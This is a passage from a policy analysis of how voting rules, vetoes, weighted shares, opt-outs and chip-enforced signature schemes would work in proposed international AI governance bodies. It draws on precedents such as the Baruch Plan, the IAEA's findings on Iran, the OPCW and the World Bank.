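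Countries vote according to their equity, meaning their shares in the project. The United States gets 52 percent and the other eight founders get 15 percent between them. The project reserves 10 percent for countries that respect its rules. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries may vote.

The other members cannot outvote the United States while it holds 52 percent of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass or block any of them alone. Approving an American training run appears to be an ordinary decision, which makes this licensing rule much safer for the United States than the one in the MIRI draft. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and the other members have at most 48 percent. These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing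 its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

It is less clear whether the United States could pass major decisions alone. If all the equity carried votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders hold 15 in total, so the United States might need all of them if no country outside the founding group voted with it.

But companies can't vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be

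52 / 77 = 67.5 percent

which is just above two thirds. More generally, if companies hold *x* percent of the equity, the United States has 52 / (100 − *x*) of the votes. This reaches two thirds when *x* is 22, so companies would have to buy nearly everything on offer.

The reserved 10 percent may not carry votes either. Forethought promises a share of the profits to countries that respect the rules, but does not clearly give them a vote if they aren't members. If the reserved share carries no votes, the United States could pass major decisions alone once companies held 12 percent.

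| Who buys the 23 percent | American share of votes if the reserved 10 percent votes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies only | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The United States might hold two thirds of the votes even before companies invest. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with at least 67.5 percent and fall below two thirds only as other countries bought shares. Forethought doesn't explain how to count unsold shares.

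In its summary, Forethought also requires at least two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so the United States would need five of the other eight, however many votes it had, and four founders could block a decision. But the treaty text in Forethought's appendix leaves out this second test and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, an American government with 67.5 percent of the votes could choose the company, deploy the model and rewrite the treaty on its own. The United States can already block major decisions with its votes, so the second test protects only the other founders, who would surely notice if it were removed.

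The American share would also be expensive. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the project paid for one such run, the United States would owe $520 billion. Congress would have to approve the money, and it has delayed much smaller sums for the IMF. Forethought doesn't say whether the United States would keep its votes if it paid late.

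The treaty is also an interim one, like Intelsat's first agreement. Its members must replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States could refuse bad terms, but the draft doesn't say what happens if the members fail to agree on a replacement.

Forethought's design would also give the founders forms of control besides votes. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches on the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If each leader could use the switch alone, New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Virginia. If it proves technically possible, Forethought would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders so that at least six of the nine would have to act together to unlock them. The United States would then need at least five partners to unlock a model, while six other founders could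 unlock one without it, even though they would not have the votes to authorise this. Forethought includes these safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project, but its treaty text contains neither.

### Chips that count the signatures

A related idea is to build the voting rule into the chips themselves. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and their colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's activity against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant casing would protect both. Governments could update the rules later, but the processor would accept only updates with the right digital signatures.

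The proposal allows two ways to authorise an update. One requires signatures from particular approvers, named in advance. If the United States is one of them, it has the equivalent of a permanent-member veto. The other requires signatures from any *k* of *n* approvers.

Suppose *n* governments can sign and *b* of them refuse. At most *n* − *b* signatures remain, and the update fails if that is less than *k*. The smallest group that can block an update therefore has

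*b* = *n* − *k* + 1

members. With nine governments and a requirement of five signatures, blocking takes five refusals. If the requirement is seven signatures, it takes three. The United States can block alone only when *k* equals *n*, which is unanimity. This is the same condition as for weighted voting, applied to members that each hold one vote in *n*.

Unlike other binding decisions, a rule adopted this way would not have to wait for Congress. If an American company's chips automatically enforced compute limits, a new limit could take effect in the United States as soon as enough governments had signed it. Congress would instead decide beforehand whether to allow or require American companies to install such chips.

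An owner might try to escape a new rule by never installing the update. To prevent this, designers could make the chips stop working unless governments regularly renewed their permission. But if renewals needed *k* of *n* signatures, as updates do, any *n* − *k* + 1 governments could switch the chips off by refusing to sign. Unanimity protects the United States best against unwanted updates, but it would be the most dangerous rule for renewals, because any single government could stop American chips. American negotiators should therefore want a high *k* for updates and a low *k* for renewals, or no renewals at all, and China would presumably want the same.

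Scher and colleagues mention renewable permissions as one way to discourage a country from leaving their agreement, although their draft doesn't require them. They also mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Neither is possible yet, and they estimate, based on earlier work by Aarne and others, that chip controls strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

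### The organisation in Shanghai and OpenAI's idea

Unlike these designs, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a signed agreement. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards. Five of the eight signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States is not among these countries, so the organisation cannot create a legal duty for it.

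The agreement is open to every state. If the United States joined, it would have no special protection in the organisation's Council, where all members sit. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that members first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Two thirds of all members make a quorum.

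The United States would be the 38th member, counting every country on SESEC's list. If all 38 voted, 26 votes could pass a decision, and the United States would need 12 other countries to block it. At a meeting with the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough, and the United States would need eight others to block.

The organisation could also start work with very few members, since its agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras worries that one country could then make decisions for everybody, but he slightly overstates the danger. With three members, the quorum is two, and both would have to vote yes unless one abstained. With the original 29, the quorum is 20 and a decision would need 14 votes, not the 13 he gives.

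Such a majority could impose fairly little. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and coordinating technical standards and governance rules, which is different from imposing them. Magliveras thinks that it might one day issue binding principles or guidelines without negotiating a new treaty, but the functions he describes don't include licensing training runs or inspecting laboratories.

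The Council's clearest power over an unwilling member is to set its annual contribution. It uses a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may take national wealth into account. If the United States objected to its contribution, it could leave with a year's notice, but it would still have to pay what it owed. Leaving would be much easier than under the MIRI draft.

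In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI organisation led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses of AI. The article does not give a voting rule, and American leadership could mean anything from chairing the meetings to holding a majority of the votes. If the body only published benchmarks and shared information, it might make no binding decisions. If it could bind its members, China would want to know how it could block a decision, and the rules for blocking would also affect the United States.

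For each design, the table shows which decisions could bind the United States as a member even if its delegate voted no.

| Design | Main decision rule | Could a decision bind the United States over its objection? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, permanent changes | Consensus of the United States and China | No | Does not apply |
| MIRI draft, emergency changes | The Director-General acts alone | Perhaps; the text is unclear | Thirty days, unless the order is repeated |
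| MIRI draft, runs from 10^22 to 10^24 | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve | Yes; China can stop an American run | Until China approves |
| Website treaty, ceiling and definitions | Majority of a 15-member council | Yes | Until a majority changes them |
| Website treaty, amendments | One negative vote defeats them | No, if it objects in time | Does not apply |
| Intelsat for AGI | Majority for most decisions, two thirds for major ones | No, while it keeps its 52 percent | Protection is certain only until the interim treaty ends |
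| Chip rules with named approvers | Every named government must sign | No, if it is one of them | Does not apply |
| Chip rules with *k* of *n* signatures | Any *k* governments can sign | Yes, unless *k* equals *n* | Until *k* governments sign a new rule |
| Shanghai organisation | Consensus, then two thirds of those voting | Yes, mainly on its contribution | About a year, if it gives notice at once |
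| OpenAI's idea | Not specified | Unknown | Unknown |

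## What would the safeguards cost in effectiveness?

A veto preserves whatever rule applies when members fail to agree. If that rule stays as strict as it was at first, deadlock only prevents the body from improving it. But a fixed ceiling on training compute gets less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the ceiling at 10^24 operations for a decade, and by the end a training run of that size could produce a much more powerful model than it could at the start.

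### A ceiling that loosens by itself

Take the invented ceiling of 10^28 operations again. If training becomes more efficient by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the ceiling does the work of

10^28 × *g*^*t*

operations at today's efficiency. With *g* = 3, it does nine times as much after two years. To keep the ceiling equally strict, the body would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10^27 by then. A government that prefers a looser limit doesn't need to propose one, because it can block the cut and wait.

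A value of 3 for *g* is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that *g* lies between 2 and 50.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a run at a fixed ceiling can do after two years | Time until the ceiling is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 4 times as much | 3.3 years |
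| 3 times | 9 times as much | 2.1 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100 times as much | 1 year |
| 50 times (high end) | 2,500 times as much | 7 months |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gains of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60. The data are thin, partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used.

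The ceiling itself might slow the gains. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured progress may come from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. The main evidence comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

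A ceiling that stopped runs from growing might therefore lose effectiveness more slowly than the table suggests. But those experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than the runs an AI body would regulate. Better training data also account for some of the progress, and a limit on compute would not stop companies from improving their data. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as compute, which should help if inspectors can enforce it.

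Even if training efficiency improved more slowly, a long deadlock could matter more than the ceiling negotiators first set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If training became ten times more efficient each year, three years of deadlock would make the strictest ceiling as loose as the loosest one is today. With a threefold gain each year, it would take a little over six years.

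Gains in training efficiency also weaken monitoring. As *The Closing Window* (2026) warns, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for inspectors to watch. The body would then have to lower its size threshold for monitoring, and a state with a veto could block that too.

### Cuts that happen unless somebody stops them

The treaty could instead lower the ceiling automatically, dividing it by *s* every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* a year, the limit in effect loosens by a factor of *g*/*s* a year, or tightens if *s* is larger than *g*. With *s* = 3, a ceiling of 10^28 falls to about 1.1 × 10^27 in two years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit is then in effect 11 times looser than at the start. If efficiency only doubles each year, the limit is 2.25 times tighter, and American companies would have a fair complaint.

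Because *g* is so uncertain, any schedule written in advance will probably be wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits, guided by tests of what models can do. If the panel only makes recommendations, a veto can block them, but if its revisions take effect automatically, the United States would be delegating a very important decision to people it doesn't control.

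Who can stop a scheduled cut matters as much as its size. If every member must agree to stop it, as WTO members must to reject a ruling, China alone could keep the cuts going over American opposition. The United States would regain its veto if any one member could stop a cut, but it would have to use that veto every year instead of letting negotiations fail quietly, and objecting openly might be awkward after a serious accident.

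Rules enforced by chips raise the same problem. In *Part III* of their study of chip controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each set of rules could expire after about three months, but that a majority of the approving governments could extend it, so that no single government could shut down everyone's chips. But if the governments never agree on new rules, the majority may keep extending an old ceiling that gets looser each time.

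### What each safeguard would do to each decision

An AI body would do more than set a ceiling. The table below assumes that under weighted voting a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, and that the United States holds 20 percent and China 12 percent. China can then block a decision only with allies that hold more than 3 percent. In the veto column, both countries have permanent-member vetoes. (All these figures are invented.)

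| Decision | If nothing is decided | Consensus | American blocking share | Permanent-member veto | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ceiling | The old ceiling stays and loosens in effect | Any member can stop the cut | The United States can stop it; China needs an ally | The United States or China can stop it | The cut applies except to states that reject it |
| Raise the ceiling | The old ceiling stays | Any member can hold American companies to the old ceiling | The United States can stop the rise; China needs an ally | China can hold American companies to the old ceiling, and vice versa | The rise applies except to states that keep the old ceiling |
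| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection | Any suspected member can refuse | The United States can refuse; China needs an ally | The United States and China can refuse; others can't | Any suspected member can exempt itself |
| Find a violation | No finding | The accused member can block it | The United States can block it; China needs an ally | The United States and China can protect themselves and their friends | The accused member can reject the finding |
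| Order an emergency halt | The training run continues | Any member can let it continue | The United States can let it continue; China needs an ally | The United States or China can let it continue | The host country can ignore the order |
| Set the budget | Last year's budget continues, or the money runs out | Any member can block new money | The United States can block it; China needs an ally | The United States or China can block it | Objectors don't pay, and the others pay more or accept less |
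| Amend the treaty | The treaty stays as it is | Any member can stop the change | The United States can stop it; China needs an ally | The United States or China can stop it | Two versions apply to different members |

For new rules, the safeguards mostly do what Americans would want. A blocking share gives the United States the best result, since it can usually refuse a change that China can't refuse alone. An opt-out lets the other members go ahead, but a lower ceiling may be useless if the country that opts out has enough chips.

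The safeguards do more damage to inspections, findings and halts. These decisions apply rules that members have already accepted, and the state with the strongest reason to block one is often the state under suspicion. If the United States and China both had vetoes over these decisions, the United States could protect an American laboratory from a malicious accusation, but China could also protect a Chinese laboratory that was cheating.

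Emergency halts are the most urgent decisions a veto could block. The MIRI draft lets the technical staff pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. This power is separate from the thirty-day power to change limits. But each council member can veto the staff's decisions, so the government hosting the run could presumably block the pause.

A frozen budget gradually weakens the body, much as efficiency gains weaken a frozen ceiling. If the number of data centres grows by 30 percent a year and the number of inspectors stays the same, each inspector has more than twice as many data centres to cover after three years. In the MIRI draft, the council adopts the budget by consensus and its members pay for it. The United States and China would therefore pay for everything at first, and either could block the budget. The draft's article on the council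 has no fallback if they disagree.

### How much time can a vote take?

The time available to respond to cheating may shrink during a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both of which agree to stop. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret restart would progress. In the paper's example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that cheated two years in would need only 5.74 months.

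Gan finds that the agreement is worth keeping as long as the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond to a secret restart. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter a restart would cost more than the agreement is worth to both countries. The response time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

A slow voting procedure could use up much of the time that inspections are meant to provide. If a divided council takes two months to approve an inspection, and the leader won't act before then, the leader would need the follower's catch-up time to be at least 8.89 months. By rough interpolation between Gan's figures, the workable period would then end around month 11 instead of month 19. His numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of real capabilities. A worried government might also restart its own programme without waiting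 for the council.

### When the United States wanted no veto

The United States itself once argued that vetoes were incompatible with enforcement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

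In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That October he said the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States’ Stand*.

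The commission approved the plan's main principles on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, objected that the ban on vetoes over punishment violated the UN Charter. But he accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

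The veto was only one reason Baruch's plan failed. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspection while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version, thought the demand for swift punishment would add little and would almost guarantee a Soviet refusal. A great power that broke the treaty was unlikely to accept punishment just because it had lost a vote.

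A year before Baruch's speech, the United States had insisted on its own veto in the Security Council. It could do this and still oppose a veto over punishment for atomic violations because it expected to block decisions about American troops and to enforce the atomic rules against other countries. A government that expected the United States to lead in AI and China to cheat might likewise want a veto over new limits but not over responses to violations.

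### Findings without a veto at the IAEA

The IAEA allows no veto over findings. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. A majority of those voting can find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Approving the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and twice reported it to the Security Council.

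| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Voted for |
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 | Voted against |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran again | 23 | 3 | 8 | Voted against |

Under a consensus rule, all four resolutions would have failed, the first because of Venezuela alone. A requirement of 85 percent of all the Board's members, or 30 votes, would also have stopped them all. If Russia and China had held vetoes and voted as they did, the first two resolutions would have passed and the last two would have failed. In 2025 and 2026 the United States got the results it wanted because its rivals could not block them.

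Events after the findings were less encouraging. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding of 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the latest vote, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The United States later joined the strikes, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. In June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not yet refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026).

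The referral came on 9 September, after the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the condition of some sites and their nuclear material. Iran said that the strikes had made safe access impossible. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China are likely to prevent any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

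The lack of a veto at the IAEA let members establish a violation publicly but gave them no way to end it. An AI body with the same arrangement could tell governments that a rival had exceeded the ceiling, but each government would have to decide for itself whether to impose sanctions, restart its own training runs or do nothing.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Members may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

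Eleven members can therefore save an inspection by not voting against it. If both countries in the dispute sit on the council, nine are enough. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection would instead go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members voted for it. If each council split evenly among support, opposition and abstention, only the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead.

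The chemical weapons treaty also protects the country facing inspection. That country can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and offer inspectors other ways to check a sensitive site. If the treaty's council decides that the country that requested the inspection abused its right to do so, it can consider making that country pay some of the costs. An American AI company would want similar protection for its models' weights, which could be worth far more to a spy than anything in most chemical plants.

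Despite this favourable rule, no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 24 years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, was still working on its readiness to carry one out in 2025 (OPCW, 2025). A member that accuses another may have to reveal how it learned about a site, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection in return. The right to inspect may have deterred some cheating, but it is hard to tell how much.

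The OPCW could also act on Syria after a veto had ended the UN's work. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give their own staff that task. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 (FDD 2025). None of this made the Assad government comply. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, describes a decade of unsuccessful pressure, which ended only when a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025.

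### Why more vetoes mean less change

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), explains why adding veto holders tends to preserve the status quo. Each holder has a preferred policy and accepts any proposal closer to it than the current policy is. A proposal can pass only if every holder accepts it, so adding a holder can shrink the range of proposals able to pass but can never widen it.

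Suppose governments compare ceilings by their exponents, so that 10^28 counts as 28. If the status quo is *q*, a government whose preferred exponent is *a* accepts anything between *q* and 2*a* − *q*, which is as far from *a* as *q* is, on the other side. The table shows what each of five invented governments would accept when *q* is 28.

| Government | Preferred exponent | Accepts | Range left if it joins those above |
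|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 24 to 28 | 24 to 28 |
| B | 27 | 26 to 28 | 26 to 28 |
| C | 27.5 | 27 to 28 | 27 to 28 |
| D | 26.5 | 25 to 28 | 27 to 28 |
| E | 28.5 | 28 to 29 | 28 only |

D's veto makes no difference, because D accepts everything that A, B and C all accept. E's veto prevents any cut. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how far apart their holders' positions are, as Tsebelis also argues. The United States would be in E's position under its present policy.

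Efficiency gains make this worse. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, then in a year a ceiling of 10^28 will allow what a ceiling of 10^29 would allow now. On the scale of today's efficiency, *q* will have moved from 28 to 29 although the treaty hasn't changed. E will then find the ceiling too loose and accept any value between 28 and 29 on that scale. The members can then agree on a cut, but at most they can restore the original strictness by lowering the written ceiling to 10^27. After that, E has no reason to accept another cut until efficiency gains loosen the limit again.

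The ceiling fluctuates around the level that the most permissive government wants. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion about chip rules that need every approver's signature. They expect the most risk-tolerant approver to determine how much risk the whole system accepts, and they expect that approver to be more tolerant in a larger group. They also expect changes to take longer with more approvers, which matters when the technology develops quickly.

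Tsebelis doesn't treat stability as bad in itself. A company planning a data centre would like rules that last, and a government may join a body only if it knows the rules won't change easily. But a veto over changes to a compute ceiling keeps only the number fixed, and what developers can do with that much compute keeps changing.

His model leaves out bargaining across subjects. China might accept a lower ceiling it disliked in return for access to American chips. The record on Iran fits his emphasis on the distance between veto holders better than a simple count of vetoes. The same five countries held vetoes in 2006 and 2026, but Russia and China were willing to act against Iran in 2006 and opposed the referral in 2026.

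### Would a body without vetoes achieve more?

Defenders of national vetoes reply, first, that governments comply better with rules they have accepted. The Montreal Protocol supports this, since its members have adopted all its adjustments by consensus and have phased out most of the chemicals it covers. But it is imperfect evidence for consensus, because the members knew that a two-thirds majority could impose an adjustment if the talks failed.

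Iran and Syria count against this reply, because both had accepted the treaties that inspectors later found them breaking. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of an American attack, so its consent may have meant little. But the United States had freely accepted the International Court of Justice's authority over consular disputes, and Texas still executed José Medellín in breach of the court's judgment. A government's consent doesn't ensure that a later government, or a state governor, will comply when that becomes inconvenient.

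High compliance can also mean that a rule requires very little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states often keep their promises because they promised only what they would have done anyway. An AI body that worked by consensus could have a perfect record of compliance because it had set a limit so high that no company wanted to exceed it.

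The other, stronger reply concerns membership. If the United States refused to join a body in which others could outvote it, the body's rules would not cover about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

Suppose a body without the United States adopts 80 percent of the useful rules it considers, while one with an American veto adopts only 40 percent. If China joins both, the first body's rules reach a quarter of the compute:

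0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The second body's rules cover all of it, which gives 0.40. By this crude measure, the body with the veto does better if it adopts more than a quarter as many useful rules as the other. Its advantage is larger for a training ceiling, because one country with enough chips can defeat the rule by staying out.

But the United States doesn't always require a veto to join. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention without one, although Congress later let the president refuse challenge inspections. The calculation also assumes that vetoes would only reduce the number of new rules. If China and the United States could veto inspections as well, the body could inspect against the host's wishes only in countries that together have about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

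## What would the safeguards cost in legitimacy abroad?

A body with an American veto can cover most of the world's AI compute only if other countries accept it. They would have to admit inspectors, pay their share and follow rules that the United States could have vetoed but they could not. Governments are more willing to do this if they see the body as legitimate, meaning that they believe it has the right to decide.

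### Fair procedure or good results

A government may accept a body because it had a fair say in the decisions, or because the decisions turn out well even though it had little say. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. Most people accept their central bank for the second reason, since they never vote on interest rates.

A growing share of governments and citizens see the UN Security Council as "both feckless and unjust", according to a Carnegie Endowment study by Patrick and colleagues. The veto contributes to both complaints, because it often stops the Council from acting and gives five states a right that the others lack. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report. Objections also come from rich Western countries such as New Zealand, which has opposed the veto since 1945 and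 doesn't want any new Council member to get one, according to the United Nations Association of New Zealand.

In an AI body, each safeguard would probably upset a different group of countries.

| Safeguard | Who would probably object | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Countries that want strict limits soon | Results: one member can stop everything |
| Votes weighted by compute or money | Poor countries, and large ones whose share lags behind their growth | Procedure: they have little say, and shares go out of date |
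| Veto for the United States alone | China first, then most others | Procedure: one country stands above the rules |
| Vetoes for the United States and China | India and other middle-sized powers | Procedure: two rivals decide for everyone |
| Opt-out | Countries with no AI laboratories | Results: the states that create most of the risk can exempt themselves |

Consensus and opt-outs formally treat all members equally, so they should attract the fewest complaints about procedure. Votes weighted by compute would attract the most. About 90 percent of the compute is in the United States and China, so the other 191 UN members would share about 10 percent of the votes, an average of about one vote in 1,900 each.

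### Shares that hardly move

The development banks have the longest record of complaints about unequal votes. At the World Bank, as at the IMF, votes depend mainly on how much capital a member holds. Governments have said since 1944 that these holdings should reflect each country's weight in the world economy. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) draws on interviews with more than a dozen directors and staff members about why the holdings still don't.

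Between 2008 and 2010 the Bank's members moved 4.59 percent of the votes to developing and transition countries, raising their share to 47.19 percent. The members also promised to develop a formula for later changes, but they have made only small adjustments since then. The United States resists a large increase for China, European governments want to keep their own seats on the board, and Japan doesn't want China to overtake it.

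When the Bank issues new shares, each member has a "pre-emptive right" to buy enough of them to keep its percentage. China can therefore increase its share of the votes only if other members choose not to use that right. The rule protects Belgium's share as well as the American one, so the distribution of votes barely changes.

The complaint is strongest for a few large countries. India has fewer votes than either Britain or France, although its economy, adjusted for local prices, is larger than theirs combined. For developing countries as a group, the strength of the complaint depends on how income is measured. Vestergaard and Wade describe their share of world income as rising from 14 percent in the early 1990s to 58 percent, but the first figure uses market exchange rates and the second adjusts for local prices. At market rates, the share reached about 32 percent in 2013, less than the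 group's share of the votes. Members of an AI body could similarly argue over how to measure AI strength.

Vestergaard and Wade warn that the World Bank risks undermining its legitimacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could reduce the Bank's influence, because developing countries that see such institutions as Western-dominated may borrow less from them or ignore their advice. But even China, which has the largest gap between its economy and its votes, hasn't left. China and its companies received more than $17 billion from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank between 2020 and 2025.

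### Two new banks

The dissatisfied governments built banks of their own instead of leaving. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to found the New Development Bank in July 2014. In the declaration announcing it, their leaders complained that the IMF's 2010 reforms, then stuck in Congress, had not taken effect and that the delay was hurting the Fund's legitimacy. Each of the five provided a fifth of the initial capital and received a fifth of the votes, even though China's economy was larger than the other four combined. No founder can block the most important decisions alone, because these need the votes of four founders and two thirds of the total vote.

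The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016, is less equal. China holds the blocking share described earlier.

China founded that bank partly because it was unhappy with its votes elsewhere, but it also had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work. It probably didn't object to unequal votes in principle, since it gave itself a blocking share. Britain, France and Germany benefited from the World Bank's voting rules, and the Obama administration had urged its allies to stay out of the new bank, but they became founding members because they wanted business and influence. The IMF reforms finally took effect in the month the new bank opened, and the bank kept operating.

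Brazil and South Africa had similar complaints about the old institutions but could not have financed a bank of that size. China could, and the complaints gave it a respectable argument for doing so. In AI, too, China is the one dissatisfied country with enough chips, models and money to offer others an alternative.

A rival institution can face the same complaint. In 2023 the Canadian communications director of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. The bank denied this, but Canada has suspended its participation indefinitely.

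### What publics think of vetoes

Governments complain about votes partly because handling votes is part of their job. Their citizens may care less about votes, or care about them in a different way. The most useful evidence comes from *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States.

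They used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers developed to find out which product features matter to buyers. Each respondent chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed on nine features, such as who holds a veto, how countries' votes are counted and which decisions are binding. By comparing how often people chose versions with a given feature, the researchers could estimate how much that feature mattered.

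Americans, Chinese and Russians tended to want to keep their own countries' vetoes, while Argentines, Indians and Spaniards were significantly less supportive, according to Ghassim's *Citizens want a stronger and more democratic UN*, published by Democracy Without Borders. Both groups also favoured giving vetoes to other important countries, and on average respondents did not want to abolish vetoes. This suggests that many people object less to vetoes than to restricting them to a fixed list of countries. Indians may have wanted a veto for India, but Spain and Argentina are not obvious candidates for one.

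More surprisingly, opt-outs were the least popular option in all six countries, including the United States, according to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. Under this option, decisions would bind only the members that voluntarily accept them. People with negative views of same-sex relationships also disliked it, though less strongly than people with permissive views.

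These answers give an American politician only limited evidence. Respondents who want binding decisions may be imagining rules that bind other countries. The option they were offered was also closer to an opt-in than to an opt-out under which silence counts as acceptance. The researchers sampled people who had signed up to answer surveys, and asked them about the UN in general, three years before ChatGPT. Still, the answers don't support the idea that opt-outs would make an international body popular with Americans.

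In a later experiment, Ghassim asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about a world government, a far more drastic idea than an AI body. Support rose sharply when the question described the government as democratic or limited it to global problems such as climate change. Support for the most detailed version averaged 75 percent in countries that are not free or only partly free, and was lower in free ones, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*. People in democracies may fear losing rights they already have. A narrow remit might therefore reassure Americans as well as foreigners.

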